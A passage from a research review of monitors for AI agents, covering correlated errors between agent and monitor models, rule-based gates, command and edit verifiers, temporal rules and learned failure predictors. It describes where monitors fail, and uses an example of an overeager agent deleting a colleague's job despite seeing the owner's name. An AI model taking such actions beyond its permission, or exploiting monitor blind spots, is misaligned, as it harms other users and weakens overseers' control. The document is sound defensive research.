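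*Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same pattern for individual models. Verifiers judged wrong answers to questions about medical images in a fresh context, without knowing who had written them. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the study adjusted for verifiers that accept too much in general and for errors that fool all verifiers. We would expect this if models miss the errors they would make themselves.

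### How often language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Helm, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. The chance rate was lower there because most of the questions had ten options.

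The results on Helm and Hugging Face are closer than they look. If two models agree for some common reason in a share of cases and choose at random in the rest, that share is 40 per cent on Helm and 34 per cent on Hugging Face.

The researchers also estimated which features of a pair of models predict agreement. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered far more. The estimates imply that two models agree 74 per cent of the time, instead of 60, when each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. The choice of model family may therefore matter more among the many open models on Hugging Face than among the leading models on Helm.

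Using a monitor and an agent from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will differ. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Comparisons of models by simple agreement can mislead, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

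*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

The observed agreement *c*_obs is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities. The expected agreement *c*_exp is the same probability for two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If both models give the right option an average probability of 0.8 and each question has four options, *c*_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If *c*_obs is 0.75, *κ* is then 0.28. A *κ* of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and a *κ* of 1 means they always agree.

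The researchers then had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges favoured models whose errors resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 per cent of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had answered 41 per cent correctly and the Llama model 51 per cent. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity still correlated with the judges' scores, at 0.35 to 0.65. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

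They also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers and found that *κ* rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise. If the trend continues and developers replace both agent and monitor with better models, the monitor may share a larger fraction of the agent's remaining errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) extends these measurements from multiple-choice questions to forecasting. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The lower correlation among human forecasters suggests that unforeseeable events aren't the whole explanation.

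*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a much lower average correlation of 0.24 between different models used as judges. Two copies of Qwen-2.5-7B that differed only in the random seed of their judge training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. With error rates of 10 per cent, the formula implies that a retrained copy would share 42 to 45 per cent of the agent's errors. A different model would share fewer, at 32 per cent, but that is still about three times as many as an independent model would share.

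### Why the 9.6 per cent overlap looks better

These results differ from the 9.6 per cent overlap that Tan and colleagues found between Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B, mostly because the studies count different things.

Kim and colleagues measure agreement only on questions that both models get wrong, which leaves out every question the second model would have got right. Tan and colleagues start from all the questions on which the first model makes a self-consistent error, and count those on which the second model consistently makes the same error. Suppose the second model is wrong on 40 per cent of these questions, its wrong answer matches the first model's in 40 per cent of those errors, and it gives that answer consistently in 60 per cent of the matches. The overlap on Tan and colleagues' measure is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9.6 per cent, although the two models agree on 40 per cent of their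 joint errors.

The question format also affects how often two models make the same error. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and usually at least one is designed to be tempting. A free-form question allows far more wrong answers, so two models are less likely to give the same one by accident. Among agents' actions, choosing which of two jobs to delete is like answering a multiple-choice question, while writing a program is more like answering a free-form one.

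The choice of models also contributes, since the 9.6 per cent comes from a single pair of models that differ greatly in size, whereas the leaderboard averages cover thousands of pairs.

A monitor's miss rate should be lower than the 60 per cent figure, which excludes the cases where the monitor would be right. It is probably higher than 9.6 per cent, because a monitor that would make the agent's error in only half of its attempts may still approve the action in a single check.

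### A stronger monitor, a different family or a cheaper one

The formula shows why the choice of monitor matters. Suppose the agent is wrong on 10 per cent of tasks, the monitor raises an alarm whenever it would have acted differently, and the two models always choose the same wrong action when both are wrong.

| Monitor | Its own error rate | Correlation | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
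| Stronger | 5% | 0.5 | 38% | 1% |
| Equal | 10% | 0.5 | 55% | 5% |
| Equal | 10% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Weaker | 30% | 0.5 | 99% | 22% |
| Weaker | 30% | 0 | 30% | 30% |

A weak monitor with independent errors would miss fewer bad actions than a strong one with correlated errors, but it would also interrupt nearly a third of good actions. A weak monitor with correlated errors is the worst of the five. Its correlation of 0.5 is close to the highest possible with these error rates, so it fails on almost everything the agent fails on and on many other tasks.

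There is fairly good evidence that stronger models make better monitors. Larger models judged answers more accurately in the tests by Lu and colleagues, and the large verifiers did best in the cross-model probe experiments. But a strong monitor gives less protection if it belongs to the agent's family, because better solvers accepted more wrong answers from models in their own family. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model being checked also matter.

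The evidence is mixed on whether using a monitor from a different model family helps. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read an answer and measured its "perplexity", or how unlikely it found the words. For a one-word answer, perplexity is one divided by the probability the second model gives that word, so a probability of 0.05 gives a perplexity of 20. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, versus 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. Models of about the same size from different families did as well as much stronger verifiers.

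However, models of the same size aren't always equally good. In one of the best results, Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B with an AUROC of 0.90, but Qwen answered 72 per cent of the questions correctly and OLMo only 56 per cent. On TriviaQA, where answers are free-form, stronger verifiers did clearly better. Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B were only one percentage point apart in accuracy there, and when Qwen checked Mistral, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85 on the same answers. A second model from another family can be less useful than the agent's own uncertainty if both models lack the same knowledge.

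Two other studies warn against judging how different models are by their families. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave, because counting developers or families may overstate their differences. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge's errors were more similar to a Gemma judge's than to a smaller Qwen judge's.

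That experiment also provides the best evidence for using a smaller monitor. In one arrangement, a 9-billion-parameter model audited the work of 27-billion-parameter models. Of the six arrangements, this one's errors overlapped least with those of the large judge working alone, and replacing that judge with this arrangement brought the largest gain, 10 percentage points. When the small model did all the work, the overlap was highest and the gain was only 3 points. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* attributes the benefit to pairing a model that tended not to reach a verdict with a more decisive one. With only six arrangements and two judges, the experiment shows that a small auditor can help, but not that it usually will. Gorbett and Jana tested no verifier weaker than the model it checked.

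How a monitor checks an action can matter as much as which model it is. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the perplexity signal had an average AUROC of 0.62, but letting the verifier solve the problem itself and comparing the answers raised this to 0.90. The two methods were almost equal on MMLU. A monitor may therefore only need to read a proposed action when the error is visible in a few words, but may need to redo the work when the error is in a long calculation.

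A sensible default is a monitor that is at least as strong as the agent and comes from a different model family. A developer should then test it on the agent's own confident errors, and on good actions to measure false alarms. If a monitor misses 6 of 30 errors, its observed miss rate is 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 39 per cent. Thirty errors are therefore enough to rule out a very poor monitor, but too few to show which of two good monitors is better.

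No choice of model will catch every error. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that look for invented references and found 30 false entries that two verifiers both missed. It suggests that catching them may require looking the references up in a database. The same applies to `ranker-eval` if the models can see only the job names.

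## Checking an action against files, tools and records

One query to the cluster shows who owns `ranker-eval`. If the owner field contains the colleague's name, the deletion is wrong, even if several models approved it. Two models may agree on the deletion because they have read the same job names and learned similar ways of matching them. The cluster filled in the owner field when the colleague submitted the job, so the field doesn't depend on the job names or on how models match them. It can still be misleading, for example if several people share an account.

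Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives the general condition. Let obs(*τ*) be what a monitor can see of a history *τ*, and let *b*(*τ*) be the correct verdict on that history. A monitor that is always right can exist only if, for every two histories that could occur,

obs(*τ*) = obs(*τ′*) implies *b*(*τ*) = *b*(*τ′*)

The deletion does not meet this condition when the monitor receives only the conversation, which is the same whether the user or a colleague owns `ranker-eval`. Even a stronger model must then block the deletion in both cases or allow it in both, so it is wrong in one of them. If the monitor also receives the owner field, it can distinguish the two cases.

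### Looking up a record before changing it

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested lookups of this kind on airline bookings. In their benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy that the tools don't enforce. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids the cancellation. When the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, 78 per cent of its failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

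The researchers put four "gates" in front of the tools that change the database. A gate is a short function:

*g*(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The gates only read the database and don't use a model. One gate looks up the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken before it allows a cancellation. The others check baggage allowances and block changes to the number of passengers or to any record the agent hasn't read. If a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

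The gates raised the success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with new random seeds showed almost the same gain. Most of the gain came from the 26 of the 50 tasks in which a gate fired, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. In an unrepeated test of the same size, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. Many runs still failed, since blocking a wrong change doesn't give the agent the right one.

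The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired, but another gate was right only 5 per cent of the time. An ownership gate could also be wrong, for instance if the colleague had asked the user to cancel the job. Gates add little when the tools already enforce the rules, as in the benchmark's retail tasks. For example, a cluster that stops users from deleting each other's jobs doesn't need a separate ownership check.

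### Shell commands that can't run as written

Measuring how well such checks work requires knowing which actions are wrong. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi specifies the correct effect of each action before anything runs. An action then has one of three outcomes: it succeeds if it has the specified effect, fails cleanly if it has no effect and the agent finds out, or fails silently if it affects the wrong target and nothing reports an error.

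For the first of two benchmarks, Althoubi took 1,986 valid shell commands from tldr, a collection of examples written by people. Althoubi then altered commands to make 1,986 invalid ones in each of four categories: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option (such as `--recursivee`) and an invalid short option. The benchmark has 9,930 commands in total, covering 482 tools.

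The verifier runs the shell's own parser on the command without executing it, looks for the program on the machine, and compares each option with a list extracted from the tool's help text and manual. If it can't extract any options for a tool, it lets the command through.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
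| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

In this test, the program and syntax checks caught every error of the kind they check for and never flagged a valid command. The option check caught 91.6 per cent of the invalid options and caused all 198 false alarms, each time because a real option was missing from the extracted list. Skipping options with one dash and several letters, such as `-name`, removed 59 of them.

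These results are weaker evidence about agents than the figures suggest. Althoubi describes the tests that confirmed the invalid commands as independent of the verifier, but they use the same parser, program search and kind of option list. The perfect scores therefore follow from how the benchmark defines an error, and the 95.8 per cent mainly reflects how many tools have help text that the verifier can read. Skipping ambiguous options caused no missed errors because none of the planted errors had that form, but the verifier would miss an agent's mistake if it wrote `-naem` for `-name`. Althoubi tried only 42 commands from a real model, all of them valid, so the study can't show what share of agents' real errors the verifier would catch.

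Four-fifths of the benchmark's commands are invalid, which also makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in practice. If only 100 commands in 10,000 were invalid, the three checks would catch about 96 of them and flag 990 valid ones. Althoubi's solution is to block commands that fail an exact check and only warn when an option looks wrong.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) ran similar checks on real errors made by coding agents. Its program, also called StateMirror, works out the assumptions behind a proposed action and checks them against the files and packages on the machine. In one example, an agent's code imports `env` from a module that contains only `Env`. On 2,508 actions labelled by experts, 94 per cent of the program's alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines this figure with the share of errors caught, was 0.817, so it must have caught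 about 72 per cent of the errors. The best language model used as a judge had an F1 score of 0.604 and took a median of 18 seconds per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror.

In 79 live tasks, StateMirror cut the agent's running time by 15.8 per cent, but the agent didn't solve noticeably more tasks. One likely reason is that the researchers found candidate errors by searching for error messages. An agent would usually have received these messages anyway and could often have recovered by itself. Catching such errors earlier saves time, but actions that fail without a message are more dangerous.

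### Edits that change the wrong lines

Althoubi's second benchmark measures that danger with 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi created the correct final file, then wrote the edit in several formats. Althoubi also changed the indentation or shifted the lines, as might happen if someone changed the file after the agent read it.

Suppose an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but someone has added a line at the top since the agent read it. The code the agent meant to replace is now on lines 41 to 53. The editor still replaces lines 40 to 52, so it deletes the line before the intended code, leaves the last line of that code in place, and reports success. If the agent had quoted the old code instead of giving line numbers, the editor could have found the code in its new position or reported that there was no match.

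| How the edit identifies the code | Correct after a disturbance | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring whitespace | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff with surrounding lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Edits that named a whole function changed the wrong one 12.7 per cent of the time even in undisturbed files, because some files had several functions with the same name. Edits that quoted the code could also fail. When the editor used the first of several possible matches instead of rejecting the edit, about 2 per cent of edits using exact or whitespace-insensitive matching failed silently. Approximate matching failed silently 39 per cent of the time when one edit changed several places.

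Althoubi's remedy, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the next best match by at least 0.20; otherwise it refuses the edit. It had one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but completed only 51 per cent of the disturbed edits to a single place, compared with 98 per cent for ordinary approximate matching.

A tool for cancelling jobs could use the same rule. One common measure of similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two names. On this measure, "ranker" scores 12/17 = 0.71 against `ranker-eval` and 10/20 = 0.50 against `rank-eval-dana`. The colleague's job leads by just enough, but its score of 0.71 is too low, so the tool would refuse and the agent would have to ask which job the user meant. The rule doesn't require knowing who owns the job. However, the tool would refuse just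 as often when the closest match was the right job.

### Rules that look only at the run

A monitor made of rules isn't necessarily separate in evidence. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested one that reads only what the agent and its tools have already produced. It has three layers:

- Layer 1 stops the run and withholds the answer at the second tool error or badly formed call.
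- Layer 2 records expressions of uncertainty but doesn't act on them.
- Layer 3 withholds the answer if it contains a number that isn't in any tool result.

Withholding answers, even at random, reduces the number of wrong ones that reach the user, so Gurram compared the monitor with random withholding. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5 per cent of answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 per cent. Random withholding at the same rate would have reduced it to 0.665 × 55.8 = 37.1 per cent. So only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from the monitor's choice of which answers to withhold.

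Even that advantage disappeared when Gurram scored the answers more strictly, by recomputing what the tools should have returned. The monitor withheld answers on 186 of the tasks that Gurram could check this way. The agent had answered 100 of these wrongly without the monitor, fewer than the roughly 130 expected from 186 tasks chosen at random. Variation between runs may explain part of the difference. Gurram withdrew the claim, made in earlier versions of the paper, that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools.

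Another experiment shows that the monitor can't detect arguments that are wrong but well-formed. Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with such a value, for example Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, this raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. Where the altered call ran without errors, the share rose from 26.3 to 71.0 per cent. Layer 1 flagged 3.2 per cent of 374 runs with a wrong argument, and 3.5 per cent of runs of the same tasks without one.

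If a user asks for London's weather and the agent requests Manchester's, Layer 1 misses the mistake because it counts errors and the call doesn't cause any. Checking that the tool exists and accepts a city name wouldn't catch it either. If the agent then reported Manchester's temperature as London's, Layer 3 wouldn't help, because that number does appear in a tool result. The check has to compare the city in the call with the city in the user's request.

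Gurram tried checking a tool call's arguments against the user's request. The check distinguished altered calls from unaltered ones, but partly because of how the experiment had created the errors, so Gurram presents it only as a direction for further work. It also works only if the user has stated the correct value, and a request such as "cancel my job", for example, doesn't include the job's name.

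Some requirements for arguments appear only in a tool's description, which makes them harder to turn into code. *Gecko* (2026) uses rules to check a call's form and a language model to check these requirements. For example, a tool may need a stock symbol such as AAPL, but a company name can pass the rules because it is also valid text. The model catches 60 to 70 per cent of such errors.

### Checking the data that an action produces

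The result of an action is sometimes the clearest evidence of an error. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system whose agents write code to process tables. A rule-based monitor compares each result with its input, and the system tries the code on small samples before running it on all the data.

In one task, the system had to average a measure of geomagnetic activity from three files, each with 8,760 hourly measurements. The files had no column names, so the agent's code used the first row of measurements as names and joined the tables on the wrong columns. A join pairs each row of one table with every row of the other that has the same value in a chosen column. If two tables of 100 rows had the same value in every row of that column, the join would produce 10,000 rows.

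The faulty code ran without an error and produced a valid table that was 260 times too large. The monitor caught this on a sample of 100 rows because one of its rules flags any table that grows more than fivefold. Another rule flagged a sharp rise in empty values in the join column. The system then rewrote the join to handle files without column names.

Khurana claims that no language model checking its own output would have noticed the oversized table. The paper doesn't test this, and a model that compared the row counts might well notice. The rule's advantage is that it always compares them, whatever the agent believes about its code.

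Khurana set the thresholds using 30 development tasks, and they can't fit every task. Averaging hourly measurements by day correctly reduces 8,760 rows to 365, but this 96 per cent loss exceeds the monitor's "critical" limit of 90 per cent. Conversely, a faulty join that duplicates every row doubles any total calculated from the table but doesn't reach the fivefold limit.

Checking results also helps when a tool's response is misleading. A booking request may time out even though the server has made the booking, and an agent that tries again without checking will book twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking the actual effect of a call and retrying only when that is safe.

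### Checking the order of actions

An action can be acceptable on its own but wrong because of what came before it. Runtime verification checks whether a sequence of events obeys a formal rule. An example from Dantas and colleagues is

**G**(¬auth ⇒ ¬access)

**G** means "always", so the rule forbids access to data whenever the agent hasn't authenticated. Before a call runs, Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), adds the call to its record of earlier calls and checks whether the longer record still obeys the rule.

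Ferrando gives a more detailed rule for an agent that repairs computer systems. The agent may start a repair only if somebody approved it within the last six steps and the agent saved a checkpoint within the last three. Each attempt to use a tool counts as a step, and so does each successful completion. If approval arrives at step 2 and the checkpoint at step 6, a repair at step 7 is allowed. If the agent runs more diagnostics and tries the repair at step 9, the approval is seven steps old and the monitor blocks it. A monitor that didn't count the diagnostics as steps would treat the old approval as recent.

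Ferrando combined this monitor with another that checks the destination and text of outgoing reports. In 34 scripted decisions, each monitor alone let through two of the six unsafe actions. Together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe ones. Ferrando wrote the scripts to include both kinds of violation, so the test shows that the monitors complement each other but doesn't measure how many errors they would catch in real use.

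The monitor also needs evidence beyond the agent's own statements. In Ferrando's system, an agent's claim that somebody approved an action doesn't count as approval. The evidence must refer to the right case. When Ferrando removed the labels that identified each incident, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to send a report about another.

A rule about order could require an agent to look up a job's owner before deleting the job. This would help an agent that had made an honest mistake, because it would see the colleague's name. But the overeager agent in the first section reads the name and deletes the job anyway, which obeys the rule. To stop that deletion, the rule must require that the user owns the job.

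For such a rule to guarantee that the agent can't delete a colleague's job, every deletion must go through the monitor, the monitor must be able to block it, and nothing relevant can change between the check and the deletion. Suppose the user owns a job called `ranker-eval`, but it finishes just after the check and a colleague starts another with the same name. Deleting by name would then remove the colleague's job, so the system should use the job's unique number for both the check and the deletion.

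### Valid actions with the wrong purpose

Suppose the user wants to cancel `rank-eval-dana` and also has an older job, `rank-eval-old`, that should keep running. Code can check the first three columns of this table:

| Job the agent proposes to delete | Valid command | Job exists | User owns it | User meant it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ranker-evals` | Yes | No | – | No |
| `ranker-eval` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
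| `rank-eval-old` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `rank-eval-dana` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows differ only in what the user meant, which the cluster doesn't record. Althoubi's checks have the same limit. They can show whether a command will run or whether an edit will reach the right code, but not whether the edit's logic is correct.

Developers can make more errors checkable by changing what the user has to specify. If the user must give a job number, the monitor can compare it with the number in the deletion call. But this makes the agent less convenient to use, and a written specification can also be wrong. Gurram examined 945 test tasks and found that in 360 of them, the stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the user's request. A monitor that enforced those lists would have blocked agents for doing what the user asked.

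If a user says only "cancel my job", a monitor can ask which job they mean or have a model infer it from the conversation.

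## How a monitor judges a run and raises an alarm

A monitor can use a language model to infer both the user's purpose and the agent's. InferAct, a 2024 method from Fang and colleagues, infers what task the agent seems to be doing and compares it with the user's request. Several monitors from 2026 instead look for signs that a run is failing, mostly without calling a language model.

### Inferring the task from the agent's steps

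InferAct runs only when the agent attempts an action on the list of critical ones. The trigger is the stakes of the action and not the agent's doubt, so InferAct checks a purchase the agent is sure of as readily as one it hesitates over. It then uses up to three prompts:

1. A model reads the agent's actions and observations and writes down the task they seem to serve.
2. The model reads the user's request as well and judges whether completing the inferred task would also fulfil the request.
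3. If the answer is no, and the action could come midway through a task, the model judges whether the agent is on the right track.

The comparison in the second prompt is one-way. Buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a vanity bench, but buying a vanity bench doesn't necessarily fulfil a request for a grey one with metal legs. In one test, the user wanted 66 by 66 inch blackout shades, but the agent chose custom-sized ones. InferAct caught the mismatch, while the other methods missed it.

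Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on online shopping (WebShop), questions that require searching (HotPotQA) and simulated household chores (ALFWorld). The critical actions were clicking "buy now" in WebShop, giving the final answer in HotPotQA, and, in ALFWorld, cleaning, heating or cooling an object or finishing a chore. GPT-4 Turbo was the agent, and they tested three models as the monitor. The five baselines included asking the monitor directly whether the run was correct, taking a majority vote of five such answers, and rating the run step by step.

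The main measure was macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding bad actions and one for recognising good ones. The first section's example monitor, with its strict threshold, has an F1 of 0.67 on bad actions and 0.97 on good ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.82. This table compares the best baseline with the better of two versions of InferAct:

| Monitor's model | Shopping | Questions | Household |
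|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.54 → 0.57 | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 → 0.54 | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.74 → 0.78 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.49 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.83 |

InferAct did best in eight of the nine settings, but it made many mistakes. When Llama-3-70B monitored the shopping agent, about 74 per cent of its alarms were right. Some false alarms came from excessive caution. For example, after an agent had correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, GPT-4 Turbo flagged the run because the apple might have needed slicing first.

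Fang and colleagues did not measure confident errors separately. Several of their baselines use the monitor's uncertainty about the run, not the agent's uncertainty about its action. InferAct will check a confident error if the action is on the list, but may not recognise it as an error. When the agent deletes `ranker-eval`, InferAct might infer that the agent is cancelling the job that matches the user's project, which seems to fulfil the request "cancel my job".

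### Learning warning signs from final results

Records of past runs often show whether the agent succeeded but not where it went wrong. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on such records. The monitor reads the run so far (the prefix) and estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps, *H*.

The training labels come from each run's final result. If a run fails after 20 steps and *H* is 3, only the prefixes from step 17 onwards count as "about to fail". No prefix of a successful run counts. If *H* is infinite, every prefix of a failed run counts, including those from before anything went wrong.

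PrefixGuard, as the monitor is also called, processes each step as follows:

- A fixed program extracts the action, tool, arguments, result and status. (A language model proposes how to extract them before training, but PrefixGuard doesn't call one during monitoring.)
- A small network turns the words in this record into probabilities over 16 or 32 types of event, which it has learned during training.
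- A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of earlier events, updates the estimated risk.
- The monitor raises an alarm the first time the risk reaches a threshold.

Huang and colleagues used runs from four benchmarks, covering 17 agent programs and 39 models. They used the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) to measure how well the monitor ranked failing prefixes above safe ones. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of failures caught. The chance level for AUPRC is the share of failing prefixes in the test, not 0.5.

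PrefixGuard had a higher AUPRC than every baseline on all four benchmarks and at all six horizons. The strongest baseline was a recurrent network that received only which tool the agent used and whether the call succeeded. PrefixGuard's average lead over this baseline ranged from 12.0 percentage points on TerminalBench to 21.9 on WebArena. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged a sample of prefixes without any training for the task, had an AUPRC of only 0.08 to 0.45.

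With a threshold meant to flag 10 per cent of successful runs, PrefixGuard flagged between 56 and 93 per cent of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two of the baselines flagged 81 to 100 per cent of failed runs on three benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, which may be too late to help anyone prevent the failure.

The learned event types are meant to make alarms easier to explain. They don't make the monitor more accurate, since a version without them scored 0.4 to 2.4 points higher. Huang and colleagues used them to condense the runs into a diagram of 5 to 32 states on average, each with its own risk. The diagram kept about 91 per cent of the AUPRC. In one example, two runs began by diagnosing the same phone fault in the same way. The successful run then changed the network mode. The failed run called a tool that wasn't available and repeated its repairs without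 changing the mode, and the monitor raised an alarm at step 13 of 20.

Adding a rule to the diagram revealed a warning sign that doesn't depend on the agent's doubt. The rule requires the agent to read something between any two changes. Among prefixes in one state, the risk of failure within three steps was 10 per cent when the agent had just read something, 16 per cent when a read was due, and 31 per cent when it had broken the rule.

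PrefixGuard can't stop an error like the deletion of `ranker-eval`, because it scores a step after seeing the result and can only warn about what comes next. It also learns from labels of whether each run succeeded, and those labels can be wrong. Huang and colleagues found that in 21 of 265 retail runs that the benchmark counted as successes, the agent had broken a rule, for example by changing an order whose status no longer allowed it. A monitor trained on such labels learns to treat these runs as good. Huang and colleagues did not measure confident errors separately, and the agent visibly struggles in the failed run they give as an example.

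### Watching a coding agent for drift

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that looks for drift in coding agents. Drift includes skipping part of the plan, repeating actions without making progress and getting stuck in one phase.

LivePlan turns the run into a graph in which each distinct action or thought is a point and arrows show the order. If the agent repeats an action, an arrow leads back to an earlier point. LivePlan also records the run as a sequence of phases: finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, patching the code and validating the patch.

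Before each proposed step runs, ordinary code checks these records for ten kinds of drift. LivePlan blocks the step for five of them, including repeated loops and submitting a patch without testing it. For the other five, such as seven consecutive steps in one phase, LivePlan lets the step run and adds advice to the agent's conversation. The advice is either a fixed message or a suggestion from a stronger language model, which LivePlan consults at most once every five steps. After five blocks in a row, LivePlan lets the next step through so that the agent doesn't get stuck.

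Detection is kept separate from advice to avoid a common problem, which is that a model that has to give advice may find a fault where there is none. In one run, an advisor that intervened every five steps told an agent to keep searching just after the agent had opened the code that contained the bug. By the time the advisor suggested a patch, the agent had decided to give up.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software issues. SAGE lets the agent finish, has a stronger model write a new plan, and runs the agent again.

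| Agent's model | No monitor | SAGE | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.2 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

LivePlan outperformed regular advice mainly because it disrupted fewer runs that were going well. With DeepSeek-V3, regular advice turned 35 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, while LivePlan turned 33 failures into successes and only 2 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because an agent can behave differently each time it runs. Liu and colleagues recommend that future studies run each comparison several times.

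These results measure how well the whole system repairs code, not how accurately the monitor detects failures. But Liu and colleagues report enough to show that drift alone is a poor sign of failure. On the related benchmark SWE-bench Verified, about 78 per cent of unmonitored runs showed some drift, while the three models solved 50 per cent of the problems on average. At least 28 per cent of all runs, or 57 per cent of the successful ones, must therefore have drifted and still succeeded, even if every failed run drifted. LivePlan can tolerate so many false alarms because most of them lead only to advice, whereas a monitor that stopped the run at every alarm would end many runs that would have succeeded.

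Liu and colleagues did not measure confident errors separately either. An agent that goes straight to the wrong function, changes it, runs a test that happens to pass and submits the patch shows no drift. The rule against submitting untested patches is more promising, because it applies no matter how confident the agent is, and the test may expose the error. But stronger agents may break this rule less often. LivePlan detected skipped phases in 81 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's runs on SWE-bench Pro and only 2 per cent of MiniMax-M2.5's, although MiniMax still failed on nearly half the problems.

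### Comparing a run with healthy ones

Another approach, used in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), is to train the monitor only on healthy runs, so it needs no examples of failure. The monitor describes each step by 43 to 60 numbers, which represent features such as the text, the token probabilities, the tool used and the time taken. A small network predicts the next step's numbers from the earlier ones, and the size of the prediction error measures how surprising the step is.

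One odd step may mean nothing, so the monitor adds up surprise over time:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *κ*)

Here *z*ₜ is the surprise at step *t*, measured relative to healthy runs, and *κ* is an amount the monitor subtracts at every step. Suppose *κ* is 0.5 and the first four steps have surprises of 0.2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The totals after each step are then 0, 1, 2 and 3. With a threshold of 2.5, the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth step, although no single step was surprising enough to trigger it. The monitor keeps separate totals for the text, the token probabilities and the actions, and uses the highest.

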